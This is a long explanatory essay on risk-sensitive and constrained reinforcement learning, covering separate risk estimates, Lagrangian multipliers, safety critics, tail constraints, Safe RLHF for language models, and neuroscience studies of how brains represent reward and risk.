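The tail is the hardest part of a distribution to learn. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 and otherwise pays nothing. Its mean return is −1, and its CVaR over the worst 1% is −100. In 1,000 tries, the agent has a 37% chance of never seeing the loss. Even with unlimited data, 100 quantiles of the kind that Lim and Malik used would all be 0, because the lowest is at the 0.5% level and the loss occurs only 0.1% of the time. The mean and CVaR computed from those quantiles would also be 0. An ordinary value estimate would eventually converge to the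 mean of −1, which is a reason to keep one alongside the distribution.

The stored spread can also be too wide. Bellemare and colleagues used deterministic Atari games, yet C51's predicted returns often looked like bell curves. They attribute this to repeated discounting and rounding to the bins. In Pong, the prediction had two peaks because the agent couldn't tell from the screen exactly when a reward would arrive, and it kept predicting the reward after receiving it. A risk measure calculated from such distributions would make the agent cautious because of its approximations and gaps in what it observes.

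More basically, the distribution describes outcome risk, not model uncertainty. If an agent has played B once and won, a network that fits this experience perfectly will predict a return of 40 with certainty. The CVaR will then be 40 at every level, making B look completely safe. Measuring model uncertainty requires another estimate, such as the disagreement between networks that Clements and colleagues measured.

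## Can risk have its own estimate and its own limit?

A distribution of returns shows only the dangers that affect the return. In a chemical plant, the return might be the yield. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, think that number should not also include a penalty for an explosion, for instance when lives are at stake. Their method defines a set of error states, such as pressure above a safe threshold, and ends the episode when the agent enters one. The risk of a state is the probability that the agent, following its policy from that state, will ever reach an error state.

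### Errors as a second value function

To learn this probability, the agent receives a second signal alongside the reward. The signal is a cost of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. An episode ends at its first error, so its total cost is either 1 or 0, and the average of that total is the probability of an error. Risk is therefore a value function with its own Bellman equation:

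ρ(s) = E[ C + ρ(S′) | s ]

Here C is the cost of the step. TD learning can estimate ρ in the usual way, without changing the estimate of the return.

Suppose the error in the coin game is ending with nothing. A has a risk of 0 and B has a risk of 0.5. For C, the risk is 0.5 after a first head and 1 after a first tail, so it is 0.75 before the first flip. If the designer sets a limit of 0.6, the agent rules out C and picks B over A, because B's value of 20 is higher than A's 15. Changing the limit does not change B's stored value of 20 or its stored risk of 0.5.

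In a longer task, the agent can't simply compare three options, so Geibel and Wysotzki search for a policy with a combined score:

ξ × value − risk

The agent begins with ξ = 0, which makes it minimise risk alone. This gives the designer an idea of whether any policy can meet the limit. The agent then raises ξ in small steps, updating both estimates without resetting them, until the risk exceeds the limit. In the coin game, A scores 15ξ, B scores 20ξ − 0.5 and C scores 20ξ − 0.75. The agent plays A until ξ passes 0.1 and then plays B. C always scores less than B, so the agent never plays it. With a limit of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the agent would have to go back to A.

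When the agent updates either estimate, it assumes that its next action will be the one with the best combined score. The value estimate is therefore the plain value of the cautious policy, and the risk estimate is that same policy's risk. For a fixed ξ and a finite task, learning converges if value and risk have the same discount factor. If the agent discounts rewards but not errors, it may switch back and forth between policies. Discounting the errors too prevents this but understates the risk, so Geibel and Wysotzki suggest learning with the discounted risk and checking the undiscounted risk against the limit.

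### What a penalty hides

A simpler design gives the agent a large negative reward for each error. With a penalty of P for ending with nothing, B is worth 20 − P/2, so the agent switches from B to A once the penalty exceeds 10. But the designer can't infer from the figure of 10 alone that B fails half the time. A fixed penalty also doesn't cap the risk. With a penalty of 12, the agent refuses a 50% risk of an error for an extra 5 in expected payment but accepts it for an extra 7. For an extra 13, it accepts an error that is certain to happen.

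Geibel and Wysotzki argue against penalties because the designer doesn't know how likely an error is and can't set a limit on its probability. They also point out that, with equal discount factors, maximising the combined score at any given ξ leads to the same policies as adding a reward of −1/ξ for each error. In the coin game, B overtakes A at ξ = 0.1, which corresponds to the penalty of 10. The agent with two estimates differs from an agent with a penalty in that it finds the size of the penalty from the limit, and it still stores 20 for B, where an agent with a penalty of 12 would store 14.

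Geibel and Wysotzki tested the method on a grid of 36 squares, with 11 error squares along two edges. One of the two goals was next to the error squares and the other was in the far corner. Each move had a 21% chance of going in the wrong direction. The limit on risk was 0.13 for every ordinary square. The minimum-risk policy met the limit on all 25 ordinary squares and had an average value of 0.442, while a policy that ignored risk reached 0.46 but broke the limit on two squares. The algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64 with a policy between these two. It went to the nearer, more dangerous goal from a few more squares than the minimum-risk policy did, but still met the limit on all 25. The method worked as intended on this grid, though there was little value to gain over the minimum-risk policy.

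The second experiment was closer to a practical problem. A tank with random inflows feeds a distillation column, and the agent has to keep the outflow near 0.8 for 16 steps without letting the tank's level leave the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Geibel and Wysotzki compared their agent with an earlier method by Li and colleagues, which plans all the outflows in advance and assumes linear dynamics and normally distributed inflows. The figures are total squared deviations from the ideal outflow, so lower is better:

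| Permitted chance of leaving the range | Li and colleagues | Agent that sees the tank level | Agent that plans in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.0123 | 0.0076 | 0.0104 |
| 10% | 0.0484 | 0.0200 | 0.0622 |

The agent that saw the tank level did best under both limits. Without that information, the learning method did worse than Li and colleagues' method at the stricter limit, so much of the advantage came from seeing the level. In a harder version, the agent also had to keep two chemical concentrations within bounds. The lowest risk it could reach was 6.2%, so a designer who wanted 5% would have learned in the first stage that this agent couldn't achieve it.

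The tank also shows why variance can't measure this kind of risk. An agent that always releases 0.8 gets a return of 0 in every episode, the best possible, even when the level leaves the permitted range. The return has no variance and no bad outcomes, so changing κ made little difference when Geibel and Wysotzki tried Mihatsch and Neuneier's weighted TD rule on the tank. If the coin game had an extra option that always paid nothing, that option would likewise have a variance of 0 but a risk of 1.

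### A price that adjusts itself

A constrained Markov decision process extends the idea from errors to any kind of cost, such as fuel used or time spent above a speed limit. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* is the standard reference. The agent maximises its expected return J subject to a limit d on its expected total cost K, and there can be several costs with a limit for each. The Lagrangian method turns this into a single objective,

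J − λ (K − d)

and adjusts the multiplier λ during training:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η (K − d) )

where η is a step size. The multiplier corresponds to 1/ξ, but it can move in both directions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes it as a learned price of violating the constraint, which rises when the agent is over budget and can fall when the agent is safely below it.

*SGPC* (2026) sets out the usual actor-critic version, in which one critic estimates the return and another estimates the cost. The actor's update favors actions with a high estimated return minus λ times the estimated cost. The multiplier λ appears only in this update, so a designer can read the expected return and the expected cost separately at any point.

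The multiplier λ can oscillate, as it does in the coin game with a limit of 0.4. While λ is below 10, the agent plays B, whose risk is 0.1 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.1η per update. When λ is above 10, the agent plays A, and λ falls by 0.4η per update. The agent therefore makes four updates with B for every one with A. Its average risk over training is exactly 0.4, but the policy in use exceeds the limit for 80% of updates.

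A single policy that played B with probability 0.8 would have a risk of 0.4 and an average payment of 19. Constrained problems often require this kind of randomness, but Feinberg and Shwartz showed in 1996 that the agent needs to randomise in at most one state if there is one limit, the discount factors are equal and the starting state is fixed. Geibel and Wysotzki considered only deterministic policies, partly to keep the agent predictable.

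In larger tasks, the oscillation also comes from delay, because the multiplier responds to violations that have already happened. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) treats this as a control engineering problem. The ordinary update adds up past violations. The paper adds one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing, so the multiplier can rise before the agent goes far over the limit. It reports less overshoot and the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates and compensates for disturbances, and treats the earlier updates as special cases. It was also tested only in simulation.

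### Refusing risky actions

A penalty discourages risky actions but doesn't stop the agent from taking them. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) uses the risk estimate to block them. Its method, SQRL, trains a "safety critic" to predict the probability of a future failure, such as a robot falling over. The agent samples several actions and discards those whose predicted risk exceeds a limit. If they all exceed it, the agent takes the least risky one. A multiplier also pushes the policy towards actions within the limit.

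The safety critic has to evaluate the policy it constrains. If it learned from all past experience, including random actions from early in training, its risk estimate would be high even for a careful action, because reckless ones so often followed. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train it on episodes in which it was already blocking actions.

They also discount future failures, so a score below the limit doesn't always mean that failure is unlikely. With a discount factor of 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen in 30 steps has a score of 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, which is below a limit of 0.05. The score rises as the failure approaches, but by then the agent may be unable to avoid it.

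The agent first practises where failures do no harm, then learns a harder task with the critic in place. In simulation, a four-legged robot learning to run faster fell in about 5% of cases, while one without the critic fell about three times as often. An agent crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits fell about 1% of the time. It took the bridge when the risk limit was 0.2 and the long way round when the limit was 0.05. In a third task, rotating a cube with a robot hand, the agent using SQRL dropped the cube least often, but an agent without the critic rotated it better.

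Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy used in the new task stays within the limit, but only under strong assumptions: the critic is exactly right, the practice data cover whatever the agent later encounters, and every safe state offers a safe action.

In SQRL, a single policy still has to earn reward and stay safe. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses a task policy that pursues only reward and a recovery policy trained only to reduce risk. The recovery policy takes over when the safety critic rates the task policy's proposed action as too risky.

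The task policy then needs to learn what its proposals lead to. Suppose it proposes driving at a wall and the recovery policy turns the robot away. If the agent records the turn as the action taken, the task policy never learns that proposing to drive at the wall makes no progress. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed action together with what happened. Without this change, the agent rarely completed its task.

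Thananjeyan and colleagues measured the number of successes per violation during training. Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method on six simulated tasks, and three times better on a surgical robot steering around obstacles, in three runs per method. Methods with a penalty or a multiplier were more sensitive to their settings. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery had failed. They suggest using the critic's warning to call in a human supervisor instead.

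### Errors too rare to learn from

A risk estimate that starts at zero stays at zero until the agent experiences an error, so until then every action passes the limit. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) raises this objection to Geibel and Wysotzki's method, because TD learning requires the agent to visit error states repeatedly before it can avoid them. Its examples include car collisions, helicopter crashes and bankruptcies.

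Strict limits make the problem worse. Even if nothing goes wrong, an agent must try an action about 300 times to establish with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, and about 3,000 times for a limit of 0.1%.

Both SQRL and Recovery RL deal with this by having the errors happen somewhere else first. For Recovery RL, Thananjeyan and colleagues gave their agents examples of violations before training, for instance by steering a simulated robot into the nearest obstacle. The method did much worse without these examples. In a task that required pulling out one block without toppling others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. Staged errors can't help with accidents nobody thinks to stage, and some errors would do too much damage to stage outside a simulator.

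### Limits met only on average

Most constrained methods limit the expected cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, but one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget. The multiplier depends only on the average, so it treats this policy exactly like one with a cost of 10 in every episode.

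WCSAC, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2021, limits the CVaR of the cost instead. It keeps the Lagrangian method but replaces the cost critic with a distributional one, as *Generalizable Resource Scaling of 5G Slices using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains. *GIN* (2022) describes the first version and applies it to automated driving. This version learns the mean and variance of the cost and assumes a normal distribution, so it calculates the average of the worst 10% as the mean plus 1.755 standard deviations. For Tetteh and Fleming's example, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30, this gives about 63, while the true figure is 100. A later version learns quantiles instead.

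WCSAC also sets the multiplier from the critic's estimate. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that if the critic underestimates the tail costs early in training, the multiplier stays too low and the agent exceeds the limit. Its method instead sets the multiplier from the worst costs observed in completed episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard methods on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25 per episode. In all nine combinations of method and task, the worst 10% of episodes had an average cost of 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine also exceeded the limit on average cost. The other one had an average cost of 19, but its return was about one-ninth of the best on that task, and its worst 10% of episodes averaged 139.

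They then tested four stronger kinds of constraint in navigation. One added the remaining budget to the state, and another gave the agent a critic that estimated the distribution of costs. As the penalties grew, returns fell towards zero, but the costs of the worst episodes still far exceeded the budget.

The results were better for simulated walking and running robots. A new method with quantile cost critics and optimistic exploration kept the worst 10% within the cost limit in every run on three of the four tasks, and in four of five runs on the fourth. It failed on all four navigation tasks. WCSAC succeeded on two of the four walking and running tasks. But ordinary Lagrangian agents also succeeded in single-run tests when Tetteh and Fleming gave them a stricter limit on average cost, so a tail estimate isn't always necessary.

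Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. All of the new method's episodes on one running task stayed within budget and had high returns, but only 7% on one navigation task were both safe and rewarding. The evidence is limited, because most results come from three runs and the two groups of tasks differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that a limit can be unattainable in practice even when the agent has a separate estimate of the tail.

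### Applying a rule to averages

An agent with separate estimates stores a vector for each option, such as (20, 0.5) for B. Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies agents that store such vectors and use a rule to choose among the options. The rule can be nonlinear, like "take the highest payment among options with a risk of at most 0.6". Geibel and Wysotzki's update builds on 1998 work by Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári, whose agents rank whole vectors of values.

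With a nonlinear rule, unlike a weighted sum, it can matter whether an agent applies the rule before or after averaging. Suppose an agent gathers food and water each day, and the smaller amount determines how well it lives. One plan brings 3 of each every day. Another brings either 10 food and no water or 10 water and no food, with equal probability. The second plan averages 5 of each, so an agent that applies the rule to the averages scores it 5 and prefers it. But the smaller amount under that plan is zero every day, so an agent that applies the rule each day and then averages the results scores it 0, compared with 3 for the first plan.

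The averages matter if the agent can store what it gathers for many days, but not if nothing carries over from one day to the next. The two calculations also give different results for limits. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, the average cost of 10 is below the budget of 25, but 10% of episodes exceed the budget by 75, so the average excess is 7.5.

A vector of averages isn't enough to calculate the average of a nonlinear rule, and even a separate distribution for each quantity may not be enough. A third plan could bring either 10 of both food and water or none of either, with equal probability. Food and water would each have the same distribution as in the second plan, but the smaller of the two amounts would average 5 instead of 0. The agent therefore needs to know how the quantities occur together. If it gathers them over several steps, it also needs their running totals.

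### Helpfulness and harm in language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If annotators give one overall judgment, they have to decide for themselves how to weigh helpfulness against harm. For example, a detailed answer to a question about how to become a serial killer may be both the more helpful and the more harmful of the pair.

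Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, ask annotators to rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label each answer safe or harmful. They train a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, with costs above zero for harmful answers and below zero for safe ones. They then use the Lagrangian method to train the language model to maximise expected reward subject to a limit on expected cost.

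Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69.0% and 66.5% of the time, respectively) than when they gave a single judgment (61.7%). The two labels also carry different information. *BeaverTails* (2023), which describes a dataset with the same two kinds of label, reports no significant correlation between an answer's helpfulness score and whether it was safe.

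After three rounds of training, Alpaca-7B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 2.5% of the test questions, down from 53.1%. In human evaluations, it gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means it would win about 89% of comparisons with the original model on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

Dai and colleagues also trained models with a fixed weight on cost, trying seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one quality but worsened the other. GPT-4 rated the models trained with the middle values, 1 and 2, below the one trained with the adjustable multiplier. The researchers wrote part of the test set around the same 14 categories of harm used for annotation, so the results are weaker evidence about other kinds of harm.

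The limit again applies only to the average. Dai and colleagues first aim for a cost of at most zero for every answer, then relax this goal because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee it. If 90 answers have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the model meets a limit of zero, although a tenth of its answers are harmful. Overly cautious answers to some questions can offset harmful answers to others.

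Several successors change the constraint:

- *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) penalises violations prompt by prompt, so safe answers to one prompt can't offset harmful answers to another.
- HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the model meets the limit, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). That paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward and cost while the model writes its answer.
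- *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the original scheme and extends it to models that handle images as well as text.

A fixed penalty can enforce a limit if it applies only to risk above the limit. In the coin game with a limit of 0.4, suppose the agent plays B with probability p and A otherwise. Its average payment is 15 + 5p and its risk is p/2. A penalty on the whole risk makes the agent play only A or only B, unless the penalty's size is exactly 10. A penalty on only the risk above 0.4 makes p = 0.8 the best choice at any size above 10, and there is no multiplier to oscillate. The designer still has to choose a large enough penalty without knowing in advance that the threshold is 10.

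### Harms nobody labelled

None of these methods can limit a harm that nobody has specified. Geibel and Wysotzki's agent needs a list of error states, and Srinivasan and colleagues' critic needs a signal that marks each failure. In the simpler version of the tank problem, the agent would estimate a low risk while sending the wrong chemical mixture to the column, because errors were defined only by the tank level.

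In Safe RLHF, an answer counts as safe if it poses no risk in any of the 14 categories. A model that causes some other kind of harm can therefore have a low measured cost, which reduces the multiplier and shifts training further towards helpfulness, even if the answers that look most helpful are the harmful ones. The cost model also makes mistakes within its categories. The version Dai and colleagues used for evaluation misclassified about one in seven test answers.

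From the second round onwards, Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the model and added the successful prompts to the training data. These attacks can reveal unexpected ways to provoke a known harm, but annotators still have to recognise the result as harmful. Adding a category of harm later requires new safety labels and a new cost model, but the helpfulness rankings and reward model can stay as they are.

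## Do people and animals keep expected value and risk apart?

Someone who has played option B many times may still prefer a sure 15, even though B averages 20. Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, describe two ways the brain could produce this preference. It might learn expected rewards and risks separately and combine them when choosing. Alternatively, learning itself might be sensitive to risk, so that the brain stores a single value for B that is already below 20. Researchers can rarely distinguish the two from choices alone, because a person would choose the sure 15 whether the brain stored 14 for B or stored 20 and subtracted a risk penalty of 6. They have therefore looked for the stored values in brain activity.

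Most of the human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that lag behind neural activity by about four seconds. They also build on the discovery that the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain resembles a TD error, rising when a reward is better than predicted and falling when it is worse.

### A single value that includes risk

In Niv and colleagues' experiment, 16 people learned about five slot machines on a screen without being told what each one paid. One machine, like option B but in cents, paid 40¢ or nothing with equal probability. Another always paid 20¢, a third always paid 40¢, and two never paid. Most participants came to prefer the sure 20¢ to the gamble, but a few preferred the gamble.

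Ordinary TD learning can produce some caution by accident. If a few losses pull the estimate for B below 20, people avoid B and the estimate stays too low. Niv and colleagues reduced this effect by mixing in forced trials, which offered only one machine. They then compared ordinary TD learning with a model that applies a utility curve to each payoff and with Mihatsch and Neuneier's weighted TD rule. The weighted rule fitted the choices of 15 of the 16 people better than the utility curve did.

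One reason may be that a utility curve also changes the value of sure payoffs. To give B an average value of 14, the curve has to put 40¢ at 28 on a scale where 20¢ is 20. A sure 40¢ is then worth only modestly more than a sure 20¢, so the model predicts that people will often choose the wrong one. But by the last session, participants picked the better machine 95% of the time when one was clearly better. The weighted rule lowers B's value and leaves the sure 40¢ at 40. Across participants, the fitted κ correlated strongly with how often they chose the sure 20¢ (a correlation of 0.90), but κ was fitted to those same choices, so this mostly shows that the rule can describe their caution.

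The scans gave a more independent test. Niv and colleagues found that activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that receives dopamine, behaved like a TD error. When a machine appears unexpectedly, the TD error equals that machine's learned value, so they could use the signal on forced trials to estimate each machine's value. People whose signal was higher for the sure 20¢ than for the gamble also chose the sure 20¢ more often, with a correlation of 0.60. With a sample of 16, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.84. The signals for sure payoffs showed no curvature that matched people's caution. This is only weak evidence against the utility curve, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

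The review *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* takes these results to suggest that risk sensitivity is integral to learning. Niv and colleagues concede, however, that the brain could learn expected value and risk separately and combine the two signals in the accumbens. Only one of their machines was risky, so they couldn't check whether the penalty grows with the spread of payoffs, as the rule predicts.

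Shen and colleagues used a longer task, in which 30 people played 80 rounds of an investment game. In each round, they decided three times how much to invest in a fictional stock, from 0 to 3 euros, and the amount determined which stock they faced next. Investing 2 or 3 euros every time had an expected return of 90 per round, while investing 0 or 1 led to an average loss of 9.75. Seventeen people mostly followed the high-investment path, six mostly followed the low-investment path, and seven had no clear preference. A learner that maximises expected reward should take the high-investment path, so ordinary Q-learning poorly explains the choices of the other 13 people.

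Shen and colleagues compared models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is lower for models that fit the data closely with few parameters. Their rule, which transforms temporal-difference (TD) errors, scored 500.14 lower than ordinary Q-learning, while a model that transforms rewards scored only 23.10 lower. The reward model had one more parameter than their rule, but the BIC penalty for it is too small to explain the gap. In the fitted curves, most people were cautious about positive TD errors and risk-seeking about negative ones.

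The risk-adjusted values from the fitted rule also correlated negatively with activity in the striatum (which includes the accumbens), the cingulate cortex and the insula. Values from ordinary Q-learning did not correlate with activity in any region, even at a lenient threshold. However, risk lowers the risk-adjusted value for a cautious person, so a region that responded only to risk could produce the same negative correlation. The correlation was strongest in the left anterior insula, where other researchers have found signals for risk alone.

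### Separate signals for reward and risk

Preuschoff, Bossaerts and Quartz (2006), in *Neural Differentiation of Expected Reward and Risk in Human Subcortical Structures*, designed a card game in which expected reward and risk vary independently. Nineteen people bet a dollar on whether the second card from a shuffled deck of ten would be higher or lower than the first. They then saw the first card and, about seven seconds later, the second. For someone who bets on "lower", the first card has these effects:

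| First card | Chance of winning | Expected reward | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −$1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/9 | −$0.56 | 0.69 |
| 8 | 7/9 | +$0.56 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1 | +$1.00 | 0 |

A 3 and an 8 carry the same risk but opposite expected rewards. Activity that tracks expected reward should rise in a straight line with the chance of winning, while activity that tracks variance should peak when that chance is near 50%.

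Both patterns appeared in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum. The signal for expected reward came immediately after the first card, and the signal for risk came a few seconds later. Because the stake was always a dollar, the standard deviation also peaked at a 50% chance, so the experiment can't show which measure of spread the brain uses.

A more serious limit is that the players had nothing to learn and no choice left to make when these signals appeared, because they knew the odds and had already placed their bets. The experiment is good evidence that the brain represents risk separately from expected reward, but it doesn't show that people use the risk signal when they choose.

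If the brain also learns about risk, it needs an error signal for risk. Preuschoff, Quartz and Bossaerts (2008), in *Human Insula Activation Reflects Risk Prediction Errors As Well As Risk*, looked for one in the same card game. They define the risk prediction error as the squared reward prediction error minus the predicted variance. A direct variance learner, like that of Sherstan and colleagues, would use the same error for a gamble with one step left. Suppose the first card is a 3 and the second is a 2. The player wins a dollar after expecting to lose $0.56, so the reward prediction error is 1.56 and its square is 2.42. The predicted variance was 0.69, so the risk prediction error is 1.73.

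Activity in the anterior insula, a region of cortex that also responds to bodily states and emotions, rose with this error immediately after each card. A slightly higher and more forward part of the insula tracked the predicted risk after a delay of about four seconds. Preuschoff and colleagues selected the insula regions using only data from the first card, and activity there after the second card still matched the size of the new errors, which makes it less likely that they had picked out a chance pattern. But the time between the cards hardly varied, so they couldn't tell whether the delayed risk signal was a response to the first card or reflected anticipation of the second.

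Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025), in *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, asked 41 people to rate the cues and outcomes they saw. The ratings let the researchers calculate risk prediction errors from each person's own expectations as well as from the true odds. The anterior insula responded preferentially to the subjective errors.

Recordings from single cells in monkeys support the same conclusion. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* reports that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, signal the standard deviation of a coming reward. Neurons there also signal the difference between the risk a cue indicates and the risk the monkey had reason to expect before seeing it.

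The human imaging study *Reward Value Coding Distinct From Risk Attitude-Related Uncertainty Coding* (2007) found that higher variance increased activity in the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex, more so in risk-averse people. Activity in prefrontal regions that coded expected value also changed with uncertainty, in a way that depended on each person's attitude to risk. This is roughly what we would expect if the brain estimated risk separately and then combined it with expected value.

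These results don't contradict those of Niv and colleagues, because the tasks differ. In most of the studies that found separate risk signals, people were told the odds, whereas the slot machine players had to learn from experience. The brain may calculate risk explicitly when people know the odds and learn a risk-adjusted value when they don't. It may also do both at once. Niv and colleagues saw extra activity in the anterior insula on trials with the risky machine.

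### Many values at once

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, proposed that the brain learns a whole distribution of rewards, as the algorithms that store quantiles do. In their account, dopamine neurons differ in how they weight positive and negative errors, so each one helps to learn a different value. In the notation used for the weighted TD rule, each channel has its own κ. Three channels would learn these values for a sure 20, for B, and for C settled in a single draw:

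| Channel | Sure 20 | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic, κ = 0.5 | 20 | 10 | 8 |
| Neutral, κ = 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Optimistic, κ = −0.5 | 20 | 30 | 40 |

The neutral channel encodes expected value, and the differences between channels show how spread out the rewards are. One population of cells could therefore provide both expected value and risk.

Dabney and colleagues tested the idea with recordings from single dopamine neurons in mice. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises their findings. The neurons differed in their reversal points, the reward size at which a neuron's response switches from negative to positive. They also differed in how strongly they weighted positive and negative errors, and this weighting correlated with the reversal point. Dabney and colleagues could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from these two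 properties. The correlation is the strongest evidence, because the theory requires it and random differences between neurons would not produce it. However, researchers' ability to decode a distribution from these neurons doesn't prove that the mouse's brain does so.

The source of the asymmetry is also unclear. Most theoretical work assumes that positive and negative errors cause different amounts of learning, but in the mouse recordings the neurons' responses are already asymmetric. *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding* proposes that the asymmetry arises from how each neuron normalises rewards, with settings that vary between neurons. Niv and colleagues found no asymmetry related to people's caution in the accumbens signal at the time of the payoff. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the mouse recordings, since fMRI pools the activity of many cells and could miss differences between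 them.

Pooling also makes the hypotheses harder to tell apart. If someone's channels had an average κ of 0.3, their values for B would average 14, which is also the value a single learner with κ = 0.3 would store. On a scan, a distributional code that is pessimistic on average could therefore look like a single risk-adjusted value.

Later studies extend the idea to other parts of the brain:

- *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports a similar link between value predictions and error weighting in the anterior cingulate cortex of primates. Neurons there also differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors, which tests the theory's account of learning more directly. The theory did not explain all the differences between neurons.
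- *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (2024) gives each simulated neuron two learning rates and fits them to recorded activity. A model with that much freedom can match many patterns, so a good fit is weaker evidence than the correlation in the mouse recordings.
- *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) simulates two types of striatal cell, called D1 and D2, which hold separate sets of values. In one version, both sets learn from a single TD error but weight good and bad surprises differently. Experiments suggest that real D2 cells are more active when the predicted reward is lower. The simulations show how such a circuit could work, but not that the striatum contains one.

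### Caution that looks like habit

Gagne and Dayan looked for risk aversion in existing data from the two-step task, a standard test of planning. On each of 200 trials, a player chooses between two options. Each leads to one of two second-stage states 70% of the time and to the other 30%. The player then chooses again and either wins or doesn't, with odds that drift over the experiment. Of more than 2,000 players, Gagne and Dayan analysed the 792 who had responded on every trial.

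Their model learns a mean and a variance for each second-stage option and calculates a CVaR from the two when choosing. It fitted better than a model based on means alone for 40.2% of players. BIC improved by only 2.67 points on average, on scores of around 370, but the improvement was substantial for many of the 40.2%. Many players also seemed to care mainly about the worst 20% or less of outcomes.

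When the model left out risk, these players seemed to learn more slowly and to repeat earlier choices out of habit. A simulation shows why. Each simulated player starts with option A, which stops giving rewards after the seventh trial. A risk-neutral player switches to B on trial 10, when its estimate of A's mean drops below its estimate of B's. The most cautious player waits until trial 13, because it has less experience of B and counts that uncertainty against B. A model without risk can explain the delay only by slow learning or habit. Habit still plays a part, because some repetition remained in the real players' choices even after Gagne and Dayan included risk.

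Gagne and Dayan's definition of risk includes model uncertainty, which Schultz, Preuschoff and colleagues (2008) call ambiguity in *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, so some of these players may be avoiding unfamiliar options rather than variable payoffs. Gagne and Dayan's model keeps the mean and variance separate until the moment of choice. But they compared it with a model that ignores risk, not with one that learns a single risk-adjusted value, so its better fit isn't evidence that people store the two separately.

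### Telling one stored value from two

Model comparisons can rule out explanations that predict different choices, as the slot machine study did for ordinary TD learning. When models predict the same choices, a brain scan may not separate them either if they also predict similar signals. *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* (Wilson and Niv, 2015) reports that even gross errors in a person's estimated learning rate barely change the imaging results. The results are therefore robust to such errors, but a region whose activity fits one model may fit a rival almost as well. The card game avoids part of this problem because its expected rewards and risks are uncorrelated by design.

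Asking people for a forecast could reveal more than giving them another choice. People who avoid B could be rewarded for accurately predicting its average payment over the next 100 plays. Someone who stores a separate mean should answer 20, and someone with only a risk-adjusted value of 14 should answer about 14. But people without a stored mean might still work out the average from remembered payments, so the test would need many machines and little time to answer.

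To find out whether a risk signal influences choice, researchers need to intervene on it. If they temporarily disrupted the insula and people took more risks while their forecasts stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that the brain keeps expected value and risk apart and combines them when choosing. If forecasts and preferences shifted together, a single stored value would be more likely.
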